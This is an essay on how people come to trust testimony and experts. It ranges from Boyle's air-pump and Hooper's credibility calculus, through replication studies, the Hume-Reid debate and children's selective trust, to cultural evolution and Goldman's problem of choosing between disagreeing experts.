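People at the far end of the chain tend to drop a result's qualifications. Roush's example is hormone replacement therapy. Researchers had found that it relieved hot flushes and helped to prevent osteoporosis, findings that have largely held up. Patients wanted a simple answer, doctors wanted to help and drug companies wanted to sell, and together they turned the findings into the claim that the therapy was good for middle-aged women. A 2002 study that found higher risks of breast cancer and stroke contradicted only this inflated claim, but it made scientists seem to have reversed themselves.

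### "Take nobody's word for it"

The motto of the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660, is *Nullius in verba*, which the Society translates as "take nobody's word for it". Paulson (2026), in *Nullius in verba*, remarks that this is at first glance "wildly hypocritical" for a body that promotes lectures and publishes journals. In the seventeenth century a member could at least bring a new telescope or prism to a meeting and show it working. Only some of the science of the time could be demonstrated this way, and modern science hardly can be.

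Robert Boyle's air-pump shows how soon the difficulty arose. The pump, which Robert Hooke largely built for him in 1659, drew the air out of a glass vessel so that Boyle could see how things behaved without it. It was expensive and hard to work, and Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, could trace only about seven such machines in the 1660s. The pumps also leaked, and according to Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, Boyle sealed the piston with salad oil and recommended mending cracks in the glass with a paste of quicklime, cheese scrapings and water. His results depended on people agreeing that the pump was airtight enough, and the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who rejected Boyle's whole approach, used the leaks against him.

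Boyle responded by increasing the number of witnesses. The Society brought the pump into its public rooms, and Hooke proposed that witnesses to an experiment sign a register. Boyle also published instructions so that others could repeat his trials. After five or six years, he had heard of only one or two pumps in working order and one or two new experiments.

Most of Boyle's public therefore had to rely on his books. In them he used a technique Shapin calls *virtual witnessing*, which means describing an experiment so fully that readers can picture it and feel no need to see or repeat it. Boyle filled his long sentences with circumstantial detail. He commissioned engravings of the actual pump, including one that showed a dead mouse in the glass. He reported failures and leaks, and he left a visible gap on the page between his account of what had happened and his interpretation of it.

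A vivid description proves nothing by itself, since a novelist can write one too, but its details give a sceptic who owns a pump something definite to contradict. An author who admits to failures also gives up some of the credit they might have had. The methods section of a modern paper serves much the same purpose. The shortage of pumps also has a modern counterpart. A reviewer of *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, in which Shapin and Schaffer tell this story, notes that particle physicists again face the problem of a unique machine that few people know how to operate.

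Readers also had to decide whose word to accept. Keith Thomas's *A Social History of Truth* (London Review of Books, 1994) reviews Shapin's later book on trust among gentlemen. Shapin argues that the early experimenters trusted gentlemen above all. A gentleman was rich enough not to need to lie for money, and calling him a liar could lead to a duel. People who depended on others, such as servants, women and tradesmen, were suspect. When Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, saw tiny animals swimming in pond water through his microscope, he had eight respected locals vouch for him, mostly clergymen and lawyers with no technical expertise.

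In Boyle's laboratory, paid assistants built apparatus, ran experiments and sometimes wrote the accounts, yet historians know only two of their names. Readers who believed Boyle because he was a gentleman were partly trusting assistants whose word they would not have accepted directly.

Thomas thinks that Shapin exaggerates the importance of rank. Divers told Boyle they felt no extra weight under water, but a mathematician found that pewter bottles lowered into the sea came up crushed. Boyle believed the mathematician. Shapin interprets this as a gentleman discounting the evidence of common people, but Thomas replies that Boyle gave plausible reasons and was right about the pressure. Boyle's contemporaries also often associated honesty with simple people, and courtiers were notorious for flattery.

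M. J. McGann, in a letter about the review, traces the motto to a line in which the Roman poet Horace refuses to swear allegiance to any master's words. On that reading, the founders were rejecting obedience to an authority such as Aristotle, and could accept a colleague's report of an experiment without breaking their own rule.

### How errors build up, and how a second chain helps

In 1699 the Royal Society's journal printed an anonymous article on how much belief a report deserves after passing through several people. The clergyman Edmund Gibson had forwarded it to Hans Sloane, the Society's secretary. In his accompanying letter (catalogued as *Letter 0601*), Gibson wrote that a good mathematician had endorsed the article but did not want his name known.

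*A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, which historians have since identified as the work of George Hooper, later Bishop of Bath and Wells, measures belief in money. If a messenger you consider five-sixths reliable reports that you have received £1,200, the news is worth £1,000 to you. If the messenger only heard it from someone equally reliable, the news is worth five-sixths of that, or about £833, because reliabilities along a chain multiply.

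The same rule applies to a scientific claim. If each of ten links preserves it 98 per cent of the time, the whole chain preserves it about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). Two separate chains of this kind will both lose it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.18 × 0.18).

A listener with two chains will not necessarily be right 97 per cent of the time, because in about 30 per cent of cases one chain keeps the claim and the other loses it, and the listener has to find out which version is correct. When the versions agree, they are right at least 95 per cent of the time, and more often if two garbled versions would seldom match. Hooper overlooked this when he gave two agreeing witnesses, each five-sixths reliable, a joint credibility of 35/36, which is the chance that at least one of them is right. If they agree on a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, the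 correct figure is 25/26.

These sums assume that the claim was true at the start, every link is equally reliable, one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and nobody further along corrects a mistake. They also assume that the two chains are *conditionally independent*, meaning that only the truth of the matter makes them tend to agree. Real chains often share links. If two newspapers rely on the same press release, and their chains share the first five of the ten links, the chance that both lose the claim rises from 3 to about 10 per cent. The hormone story breaks another assumption, because doctors, companies and patients all had reasons to simplify it in the same direction, so hearing it from all three added little.

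A reader can correct some mistakes with a pocket calculator. Roush uses the multiplication rule to explain why a careful author should expect a book to contain an error somewhere, and says that someone who is 99 per cent confident in each of 59 independent claims should be about 95 per cent confident that at least one is wrong. The correct figure is about 45 per cent, since 0.99⁵⁹ is about 0.55, but the larger point still holds. Roush's answer would be right for someone who was 95 per cent confident in each claim.

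Hooper also saw that writing helps because a written copy may last a century or two, so a claim passes through far fewer hands than it would by word of mouth, and because several copies can survive in different places. A journalist who reads the original paper instead of another newspaper's story also shortens the chain of reports.

### How often published findings survive repetition

A result can be reported accurately at every step and still be false if the experimenters were wrong. One way to check is to run the study again with new data, which researchers call *replication*. In 2015 a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36 per cent of the replications found one.

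As part of SCORE, Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Counting each paper once, 49 per cent replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant result with the same pattern as the original. About 40 per cent showed no significant effect, and about 10 per cent showed a significant one with an opposing pattern.

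The effects were also smaller in the replications. The typical correlation, which measures how closely two things go together on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

One reason for the drop is that journals prefer positive results. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of the claims were significant. When a real effect is weak, a small study is likely to find it significant only if chance exaggerates it, so the published figure tends to be too high. Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size, and their median chance of doing so was 99.6 per cent.

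A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. The new study may have missed a real effect, or conditions may have changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. It isn't obvious whether someone repeating it today should use Obama again or the current president. The success rate of replications also depends on the definition of success. Thirteen measures gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The highest came from pooling the old data with the new, which uses the original data as evidence in a test of the original claim.

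Laboratory biology has a similar problem. In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 56 laboratories repeated Brazilian scientists' experiments that used three common methods. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026) reports that of the 47 experiments with valid repetitions, between 15 and 45 per cent replicated, depending on the criterion. The original effects were typically 60 per cent larger than those found in the repetitions.

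A person who reads about a single new finding in social science should therefore give it roughly even odds of replicating, and should expect the effect to be smaller than reported. These replication projects provide much less evidence about claims that many laboratories have already tested, because they mostly started from individual published results.

### New findings and laws that engineers use

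Unlike a new finding, the rule that a kettle's heating power rises with the square of the voltage has been tested through wide use. Engineers use it and related rules to design heaters, cables and fuses, and a serious mistake in them would make some of these devices overheat or fail to work. If a false rule had only a one-in-ten chance of causing a noticeable failure each time someone relied on it, the chance of it going unnoticed through 100 independent uses would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Engineers' uses are not fully independent, and safety margins can hide small errors, but engineers have used these rules far more than 100 times.

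Practical use tests only the part of a claim on which the use depends. The incorrect equal-time explanation of lift appeared in textbooks beside sound formulas for decades, because nobody needed it to build a wing. Newton's mechanics, as Roush notes, still works well in familiar conditions, although physicists no longer think it correctly describes what keeps a planet in its orbit. So a layperson has better grounds for trusting a formula, within the range where engineers use it, than for trusting the explanation that comes with it. A striking psychology experiment from 2012 that nobody has repeated or built on is also no better tested for being described in a textbook.

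When people use a result, they also find and correct errors made in passing it on. If a printer drops the square from the formula for heating power, students will get the wrong answer in the laboratory, and one of them will probably complain. But if a newspaper doubles the size of an effect in social psychology, its editors may never hear about the mistake, because no everyday device depends on the figure.

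## Why people accept what they are told

Most readers of that newspaper will believe the doubled figure, because it looks plausible and they have no reason to suspect the editors. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether people are entitled to such beliefs. The Scottish philosopher David Hume held in *Of Miracles* (1748) that trust in testimony has to rest on experience of how reliable it is. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people may believe what they hear until they find a reason not to.

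### Hume, Reid and the child who has checked nothing

Hume saw no necessary connection between someone's saying a thing and its being true. He thought people believe witnesses because they are "accustomed to find a conformity" between reports and facts. Their belief should therefore weaken when the witnesses are few, contradict each other, have something to gain or describe something unusual. Hume gives the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thought he "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience resembled frost. The example is awkward for Hume's view, because much of physics is as foreign to everyday experience as frost was to the prince.

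Reid thought that human nature contains two dispositions that fit together, one to tell the truth and the other to believe what we hear. He held that even great liars tell a hundred truths for every lie, and that children believe everything they are told until they meet with deceit. Reid put testimony on a level with perception. On this view, a baby may believe its mother without first proving that she is reliable, just as it may believe its eyes.

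Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses two modern versions of Reid's position. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993) entitles people to accept as true anything they understand that someone presents as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Burge does not mean this as a finding about how honest people are, and the entitlement does not depend on experience of their honesty. Richard Foley (1994) holds that every speaker has some authority for a listener who knows nothing about them. Foley calls this *fundamental* authority. A speaker has *derivative* authority when the listener has reason to think them well informed.

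Goldman suspects that philosophers such as Burge, Foley and C. A. J. Coady adopted these principles partly because Hume's approach looked hopeless. The philosopher H. H. Price had explained the difficulty in a 1967 Gifford Lecture, *Belief and Evidence (II)*. Price considered the rule that what people say is more often true than false. To support this rule by experience, someone might check a tenth of what they hear and then decide how far to trust the rest, but nobody in a literate society checks anywhere near that much. A traveller can confirm that the post office is where a passer-by said it was, but not that the emperor Septimius Severus died at York. Price thought that even a rule that one statement in five is true would go beyond anybody's evidence.

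Price blamed both the small number of checks and the great variety of things people believe, but the variety is the real problem. A random sample of a thousand statements would reveal the error rate about equally well whether the person had heard ten thousand or ten million. However, people check directions and opening hours and not claims about emperors or electrons, much like the layperson who tested only the easy claims in the physics handbook.

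A follower of Hume can reply that nobody needs to know how reliable testimony is in general. A friend may be an excellent source on her puppy and a poor one on politics, so a listener needs evidence about this speaker on this subject. Philosophers call this view *local reductionism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two problem cases for this view. A traveller who has just arrived in a country asks a stranger the way to a hotel and seems entitled to believe the answer. A three-year-old seems entitled to believe a parent, but has not lived long enough to confirm many of the parent's reports.

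Goldman thinks the three-year-old may have more evidence than this objection allows. At first, adults mostly tell a child about objects in plain view, such as a furry cat or a toy under the piano. The child sees the cat and sees that the speaker is looking at it too. Children may therefore gather good evidence, very early, that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know.

Goldman does not press the point, and raises a difficulty in a footnote. A baby has to learn what "cat" means, and may do so by assuming that the speaker is talking about the animal they are both looking at. If so, the baby has not discovered that speakers talk about what they can see, because it had to assume this to learn the word. Also, a child who has found adults reliable about things in view has learned little about how adults form beliefs about things that nobody in the room can see, such as germs.

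Reid's side has the opposite problem, because a right to believe by default seems to allow gullibility. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jennifer Lackey, someone finds a notebook dropped by visiting aliens, which appears to contain a statement in English that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt this, but doesn't know whether the aliens keep diaries, write fiction or use English words as we do, so believing it would be foolish. Elizabeth Fricker compromises by requiring positive reasons for trust from adults but not from young children.

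For adults, the two sides usually reach the same practical conclusion. Goldman imagines a driver resting with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The driver may well believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. Reid's and Hume's followers would both stop believing the speaker at that point, but Reid's would say that the driver had a right to trust and lost it, and Hume's that the driver had evidence and then got better evidence. Fricker's compromise looks right for physics lessons too. A five-year-old pupil can hardly avoid trusting the teacher, while an adult has had decades to notice that electricians' advice generally works and astrologers' generally does not.

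### What children believe about germs

Germs are a useful test of how credulous children are, because children cannot see them but are constantly told about them. In studies reviewed by Lane and Shafto (2017), children aged three and a half often explained an illness by contact with germs, and children aged four or five often predicted that a person who touched germs would get sick.

Harvard psychologist Paul Harris and his colleagues asked children whether various invisible things exist, and whether they were very sure or not so sure. Harris told Live Science, in *How Children Learn About God and Science*, that children typically said they were very sure germs exist. They said this less often about God. Yet Harris explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Monsters, tooth fairies, God, and germs!* (2004) that four- and five-year-olds who believe in germs do not know what germs look like.

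In *Scientific and religious beliefs are primarily shaped by testimony* (2024), a review of earlier research, Shaocong Ma, Ayse Payir, Niamh McLoughlin and Harris argue that people's confidence in both germs and God depends mainly on how credible their sources are and how many people agree. They reject the idea that children are surer of germs because they have felt their effects. A child who watches a relative fall ill sees only the illness, and learns from other people that a virus caused it.

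The way adults talk may also affect what children believe. Harris points out that nobody says "I believe in germs". Parents just tell the child to wash, whereas they assert God's existence more strenuously, which may suggest to a child that somebody doubts it. In *Beliefs about Unobservable Scientific and Religious Entities*, 25 American parents and their five- to seven-year-olds rated their confidence separately, and both parents and children were more confident about the scientific entities than the religious ones. But the sample is small, and parents and children share other influences besides conversation, such as hygiene routines and medical care.

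Researchers have found the same gap in confidence in Iran. *Two Concepts of Belief Strength* cautions that "very sure" can express two things: how likely a person thinks something is and how much the belief matters to who they are. A child who says they are very sure about God may partly mean that their family is religious. If so, the real gap in confidence is wider than the researchers measured.

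Children's knowledge of germs is also limited. *It kinda has like a mind*, a study of beliefs about COVID-19 and the common cold, found that children knew that viruses cause disease and how they spread, but generally not what happens inside the body. Some pictured viruses as small creatures that grow and move by themselves. They had learned the effect and supplied their own explanation, like adults who know that wings produce lift.

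### Whom children trust

Lane and Harris (2014) note that even young children often reject what they hear when it conflicts with what they see or think, contrary to Reid's view that children believe everything. In a later study of 192 children aged three to eight, Lane and Harris (2015) found that the children put more trust in speakers with relevant expertise and in claims that fitted their intuitions.

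Experimenters test whether children keep track of accuracy by letting a child watch two people name familiar objects. One of them gets names wrong, calling a bottle a bear, for example. The two then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child what it is called. In *Preschoolers monitor the relative accuracy of informants*, Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues (2007) varied how often each speaker was right, comparing 100 per cent with 0, 100 with 25, 75 with 0 and 75 with 25. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker in all four conditions. Three-year-olds did so only when that speaker had made no mistakes, which suggests that they distrust anyone who has made even one.

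This is a small-scale version of the spot check of the physics handbook. The result supports Hume less than it seems to, because the children have to choose between two speakers who disagree. Even a child who believed everybody by default would have to choose, and might consider accuracy only then. Studies in which children can check a speaker against their own observations provide better evidence. Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) report that four- and five-year-olds who can do this reduce their trust in that speaker.

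Younger children often miss falsehoods, and psychologists disagree about why. They may not yet grasp that a person can assert something false. *Epistemology for Beginners* proposes instead that they can grasp this but seldom use the ability because they are trusting. If that is correct, Reid was right that children start by trusting what they are told, and within a few years they also develop the habit Hume described of tracking how reliable people have been.

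### Copying steps that seem pointless

Children also copy actions whose purpose they cannot see. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) describes a 1993 experiment in which children and chimpanzees watched someone use a rake to pull in out-of-reach sweets. The demonstrator held it with the tines down, so many sweets slipped through the gaps. When given the rake, the chimpanzees turned it over and got more sweets, while the children tended to use it as the demonstrator had.

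Psychologists call this *overimitation*. Children do it selectively, copying what the demonstrator seems to have done on purpose. Children who watched an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead tended to do the same, but much less often when her hands had been occupied, presumably because they thought she used her forehead only because her hands weren't free. Adults overimitate too. In a 2012 study, they stopped only when the experimenters told them that the demonstrator was a novice.

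These results do not show whether the children believe that the odd steps work. A child may use the rake badly because the adult evidently wants it done that way, just as a guest may copy the host's table manners without thinking they improve the food.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich explain people's tendency to accept what they are told by the kind of knowledge that human groups depend on. Over many generations, societies have accumulated adaptations too complex for one generation to develop alone (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022, *Children as cultural explorers*). Sir John Franklin's ships got stuck in the Canadian Arctic in 1846, and his whole crew died in a region that the Inuit considered rich. The Inuit could not easily reinvent their own techniques either. Levy recounts that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many older members of one group, and the survivors lost the designs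 of their kayaks and snow houses until they relearned them from another group around 1862.

Henrich's favourite example is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the solid part for two days before baking it. This takes about a quarter of their working day. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents sudden poisoning, so a cook who experimented would conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. Her family would develop symptoms of chronic poisoning years later, and nobody would connect them with the skipped steps.

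One household could not realistically run such an experiment. Suppose that leaving out a step raises each person's yearly risk of an illness from 2 to 4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the household would need about 1,100 person-years of eating the food prepared each way. For a family of six, that is roughly 190 years with the step and another 190 without it.

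A region with thousands of families can settle on a healthy recipe even if nobody keeps records or knows why it works. Some families leave out a useful step and fall ill more often. If people copy healthy families more than sickly ones, the full recipe spreads, and a later cook may add another useful step. Indigenous Americans who cooked maize with wood ash or lime avoided pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin, because the alkali releases the niacin in the grain. When ethnographers asked why they did this, the cooks often said only that it was their custom.

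### The wheel that improved

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi (2019) tested this idea in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They were arranged in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain then saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

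Two things affect the wheel's speed. The first is how far the weights are from the hub. If the frame weighs almost nothing and the weights are all at the same distance, the acceleration of a wheel that rolls without slipping is

a = g sin θ / (1 + d²/R²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ the slope of the track, d the distance of the weights from the hub and R the radius of the wheel. Moving the weights from the rim to halfway in raises the acceleration by 60 per cent and shortens the run by about a fifth. The other influence is balance, because a weight left further out at the top of the wheel gives it an extra push as it starts to fall.

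The wheels got faster along the chains. After their attempts, participants also predicted which wheel in a pair would be faster, and the last people in the chains did no better than the first. In a second set of chains, each participant could also pass on a written theory, but this did not improve overall understanding either. Most theories covered only one of the two influences on speed, and people who received such a theory tended to explore that influence and neglect the other.

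So a group can improve a device without anyone understanding it better, at least when the device is simple and people see a number on a screen after every attempt. People get no such feedback on most of their beliefs about the world. François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) disputed even the laboratory result in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheel improved. The two results conflict, and a quiz about pairs of wheels may miss partial understanding. Both experiments support the idea that people can inherit a good wheel from someone who could not explain it.

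The wider evolutionary account has weaknesses too. Its examples are practices that worked, and nobody has counted the useless or harmful ones that people copied just as closely. People who imitate a successful hunter will copy his lucky charm along with his traps. Copying also fails when somebody changes a detail without knowing that it matters. The Royal Navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice, then switched to limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and pumped the juice through copper pipes, which destroyed most of the vitamin. Voyages on fast ships were too short for the problem to show until 1875, when a British Arctic expedition with plenty of lime juice came down with scurvy.

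People can also inherit a sound practice together with a false reason for it. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid the more toxic seafood, which lowers their risk of miscarriage. According to Levy, some of them say that a mother who eats shark might have a child with rough skin. Such a reason can survive because being wrong about it has no practical consequences, as with the equal-time explanation of lift or a family's mistaken beliefs about electrons.

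### Why people overlook how much they borrow

One reason people do not notice how heavily they depend on others is that they overestimate their own understanding, as Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. Participants then wrote out step by step how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

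Boastfulness alone does not explain the participants' high ratings. Their ratings fell much less when the questions concerned facts, such as the capitals of countries, and they judged their knowledge of procedures and film plots fairly well. People know at once whether they can name a capital. With a lock, they can picture the key and the turning cylinder, and they mistake this picture for an explanation until they have to say what the pins do. Because people rarely have to explain how a lock works, they rarely notice that they don't fully understand it.

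Knowing that other people understand something can add to the illusion that we understand it ourselves. In *Your understanding is my understanding*, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) described made-up natural phenomena, such as a newly discovered rock that glows. Some participants read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon, and others that scientists could not yet explain it. Nobody read an explanation, but participants rated their own understanding higher when they thought that scientists understood. The effect disappeared when the scientists were said to be keeping their explanation secret.

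Sloman and Rabb concluded that people fail to separate what they know from what their community knows. The secrecy result is also open to a more charitable interpretation. If someone takes "How well do you understand this?" to mean roughly "Could you come to understand this if you had to?", then a published explanation, unlike a secret one, is a good reason to give a higher rating. But the person is still claiming an understanding that someone else has, and may feel no need to ask whether that other person is reliable.

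The same blurring may affect how people describe their reasons, since those who have heard that there is evidence may well count themselves as having it. In *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* (Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo, 2023), participants reported relying on evidence and on how well a belief explains things. Yet when Shtulman's students had to write down why they believed in electrons or black holes, more than half of their reasons were deferential.

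### Whom people say they trust

The largest recent survey of trust in scientists is *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues. They asked 71,922 people twelve questions about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and every country averaged above the midpoint, from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt.

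People rated scientists' ability well above their character. While 78 per cent thought scientists qualified to do important research, only 57 per cent thought most of them honest, and 42 per cent thought they pay attention to other people's views. A listener needs a source to be both able and honest, so the lower rating for honesty limits trust. The questions were about scientists as a group, so a respondent can rate them highly and still reject what they report about vaccines.

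Science is among the more trusted professions. In a 32-country Ipsos poll published in 2024, 58 per cent of people rated doctors trustworthy, 56 per cent scientists, 54 per cent teachers and 15 per cent politicians.

The Pew Research Center found in October 2024 that 76 per cent of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest, down from 87 per cent in April 2020. The 2024 figure was 88 per cent among Democrats and 66 per cent among Republicans. Hardly anyone in either party has checked a scientist's work, so this gap probably comes more from what each side hears about scientists than from what it has seen them do.

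## Choosing between experts who disagree

People who trust scientists in general still have to decide what to believe when two scientists contradict each other. Suppose one engineer tells a homeowner that the cracks in a wall are harmless, and another says that the house is sinking. Goldman calls this the "novice/2-expert problem". The homeowner has to decide whom to believe without time to train as an engineer.

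A third engineer could judge the other two by what they themselves know about foundations. The homeowner can't, but neither can a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses, and the juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether laypeople can make similar checks on experts, and suggests five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how each handles the other's objections
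2. agreement from further experts
3. other experts' opinion of the two, including their credentials
4. the interests and biases of each
5. their track records

### Arguments and rebuttals

Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if a layperson can check it from personal knowledge and *esoteric* if not. For example, a homeowner can measure a crack that an engineer says is four millimetres wide, but can't tell whether the clay under the house is shrinking. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the homeowner usually can't judge whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion.

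A homeowner whose engineers disagree can watch how they argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority* and treats it as a fallible sign of expertise. He gives much less weight to quick, fluent replies, because a coached witness can produce those without knowing the subject.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that even answering objections is almost no evidence of expertise, because a well-prepared debater will always outshine a genuine expert who doesn't debate well. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, similarly argues that a layperson can see that someone has raised an objection, but quacks can raise objections too, and it takes an expert to see whether they are good ones.

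A narrower test, whether someone responds to counterevidence, is less open to this criticism. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) imagines someone who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. Anderson calls such behaviour "dialogic irrationality".

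Ignoring a rebuttal counts against a speaker more than offering one counts in their favour. The denier could have answered falsely that two of the animals were reptiles, and the listener would have learned nothing from the exchange.

### How much a second expert adds

The homeowner could also ask more engineers. How much each opinion adds depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that opinion if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If an expert endorses true claims of a certain kind with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2, the expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

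If an expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, an endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A layperson who gives the claim a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would then put the odds at 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If an equally reliable and independent expert rejects the claim, the rejection multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The layperson is back at 10 per cent and needs some other reason to prefer one of the experts.

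If both experts endorse the claim, the combined ratio is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

where H means that the claim is true, and X and Y mean that the first and second experts endorse it. The second bracket measures what the second expert adds once the layperson has heard the first.

If the two experts' opinions are conditionally independent, with no copying or shared influence, the second bracket is also 4. If the second expert always believes what the first one does, both probabilities in that bracket are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. If the second expert copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently, the probabilities are 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the ratio is 1.5.

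| Second expert | Ratio added | Combined ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 1 | 4 | 31% |
| Copies half the time | 1.5 | 6 | 40% |
| Independent | 4 | 16 | 64% |

Goldman's principle applies to more than blind followers. A colleague who goes along with the first expert only 80 or 40 per cent of the time still adds no evidence, provided the colleague is just as likely to go along when the claim is false as when it is true. The agreement of a guru's thousand disciples may therefore add nothing to the guru's own word, and hearing a rumour from four people who all got it from the same source is no better evidence than hearing it once.

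A minority can outweigh a majority. If two independent experts endorse a claim, while a third rejects it along with four blind followers, the combined ratio is 16 × 1/4, or 4 in favour of the claim, although opponents outnumber supporters five to two. Goldman assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary biologists do, so he says that creationists would not become more credible than the biologists by outnumbering them.

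Experts can be independent without working in isolation. An engineer who checks a colleague's report for faults and finds none adds evidence that it is right, because they might have caught a mistake. But the homeowner may not know whether the second engineer did this or only glanced at the conclusion. Levy adds that scientists have to rely on each other, and that how much they should do so varies from field to field. When climate sceptics accuse climatologists of groupthink, an outsider can't easily tell whether the climatologists rely on each other too much.

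### Doubts about counting heads

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that laypeople are sometimes right to side with the view that more experts hold.

A follower can add to the evidence by choosing well whom to follow. Suppose the homeowner thinks an engineer is equally likely to be a good one, with the probabilities above, or a guesser who endorses half of all claims, true or false. The engineer's endorsement then has a ratio of only 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. The homeowner then learns that a careful neighbour follows this engineer in everything. If the neighbour would pick a good engineer over a guesser nine times in ten, the engineer is 90 per cent likely to be good, and the ratio rises to 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. The homeowner therefore has good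 reason to be more confident in the engineer's verdict, even though the neighbour knows nothing about this wall and would have repeated any verdict.

Goldman's calculation is still correct when the layperson already knows how reliable the first expert is. But laypeople often don't know this, and the calculation leaves out what an expert's followers reveal about it. The thousandth follower reveals little, however, if most followers joined because of the size of the crowd. Economists call this an *information cascade*: people copy the choices they see others make, so a very large number of choices may reflect the information of the first few people.

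Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, suggests asking how predictable the agreement was. If someone could have been certain in advance that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion counts only as much as one person's. This is easier to apply than Goldman's formula because it doesn't require knowing who copied whom. For example, a homeowner can guess that two engineers from the same firm will back each other up.

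Predictable agreement can also come from how people enter a group. The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that those who study the case for an unusual claim in depth are mostly people whom its early arguments persuaded, because the others lose interest and leave. Suppose the case has ten steps, and each step convinces a random 80 per cent of the people who reach it. Of 1,000 people who start, only about 107 will accept all ten steps (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Nearly 90 per cent will have rejected the case at some step, but everyone who has studied the whole case will be a believer. The believers will also notice that most people find any one sceptic's objection mistaken, since 80 per cent of people accept the step that the sceptic rejected.

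They would be just as unanimous if the claim were false, as long as the steps were equally persuasive. Ordinary sciences filter people this way too. Students who doubt that the Earth is old, for example, seldom become geologists. This filtering makes agreement within a field weaker evidence than it appears, though it doesn't show that the field is wrong. The judgment of people who had to hear the whole case would be stronger evidence.

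### Credentials

An engineer's degree shows that the engineer once passed a university's examinations. Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A degree is therefore only as good as its field, since someone could hold excellent qualifications in astrology.

A qualification is also better evidence of past competence than of present competence. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Citation counts can mislead too, because controversial papers attract many citations and researchers tend to cite members of their own camp.

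Fake degrees exist, but people with a stake in a dispute often do better by finding someone whose credentials are real. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of America's National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of groups that organized to cast doubt on scientific findings. Such groups have also created their own institutes and prizes, which may impress people who don't know the established ones.

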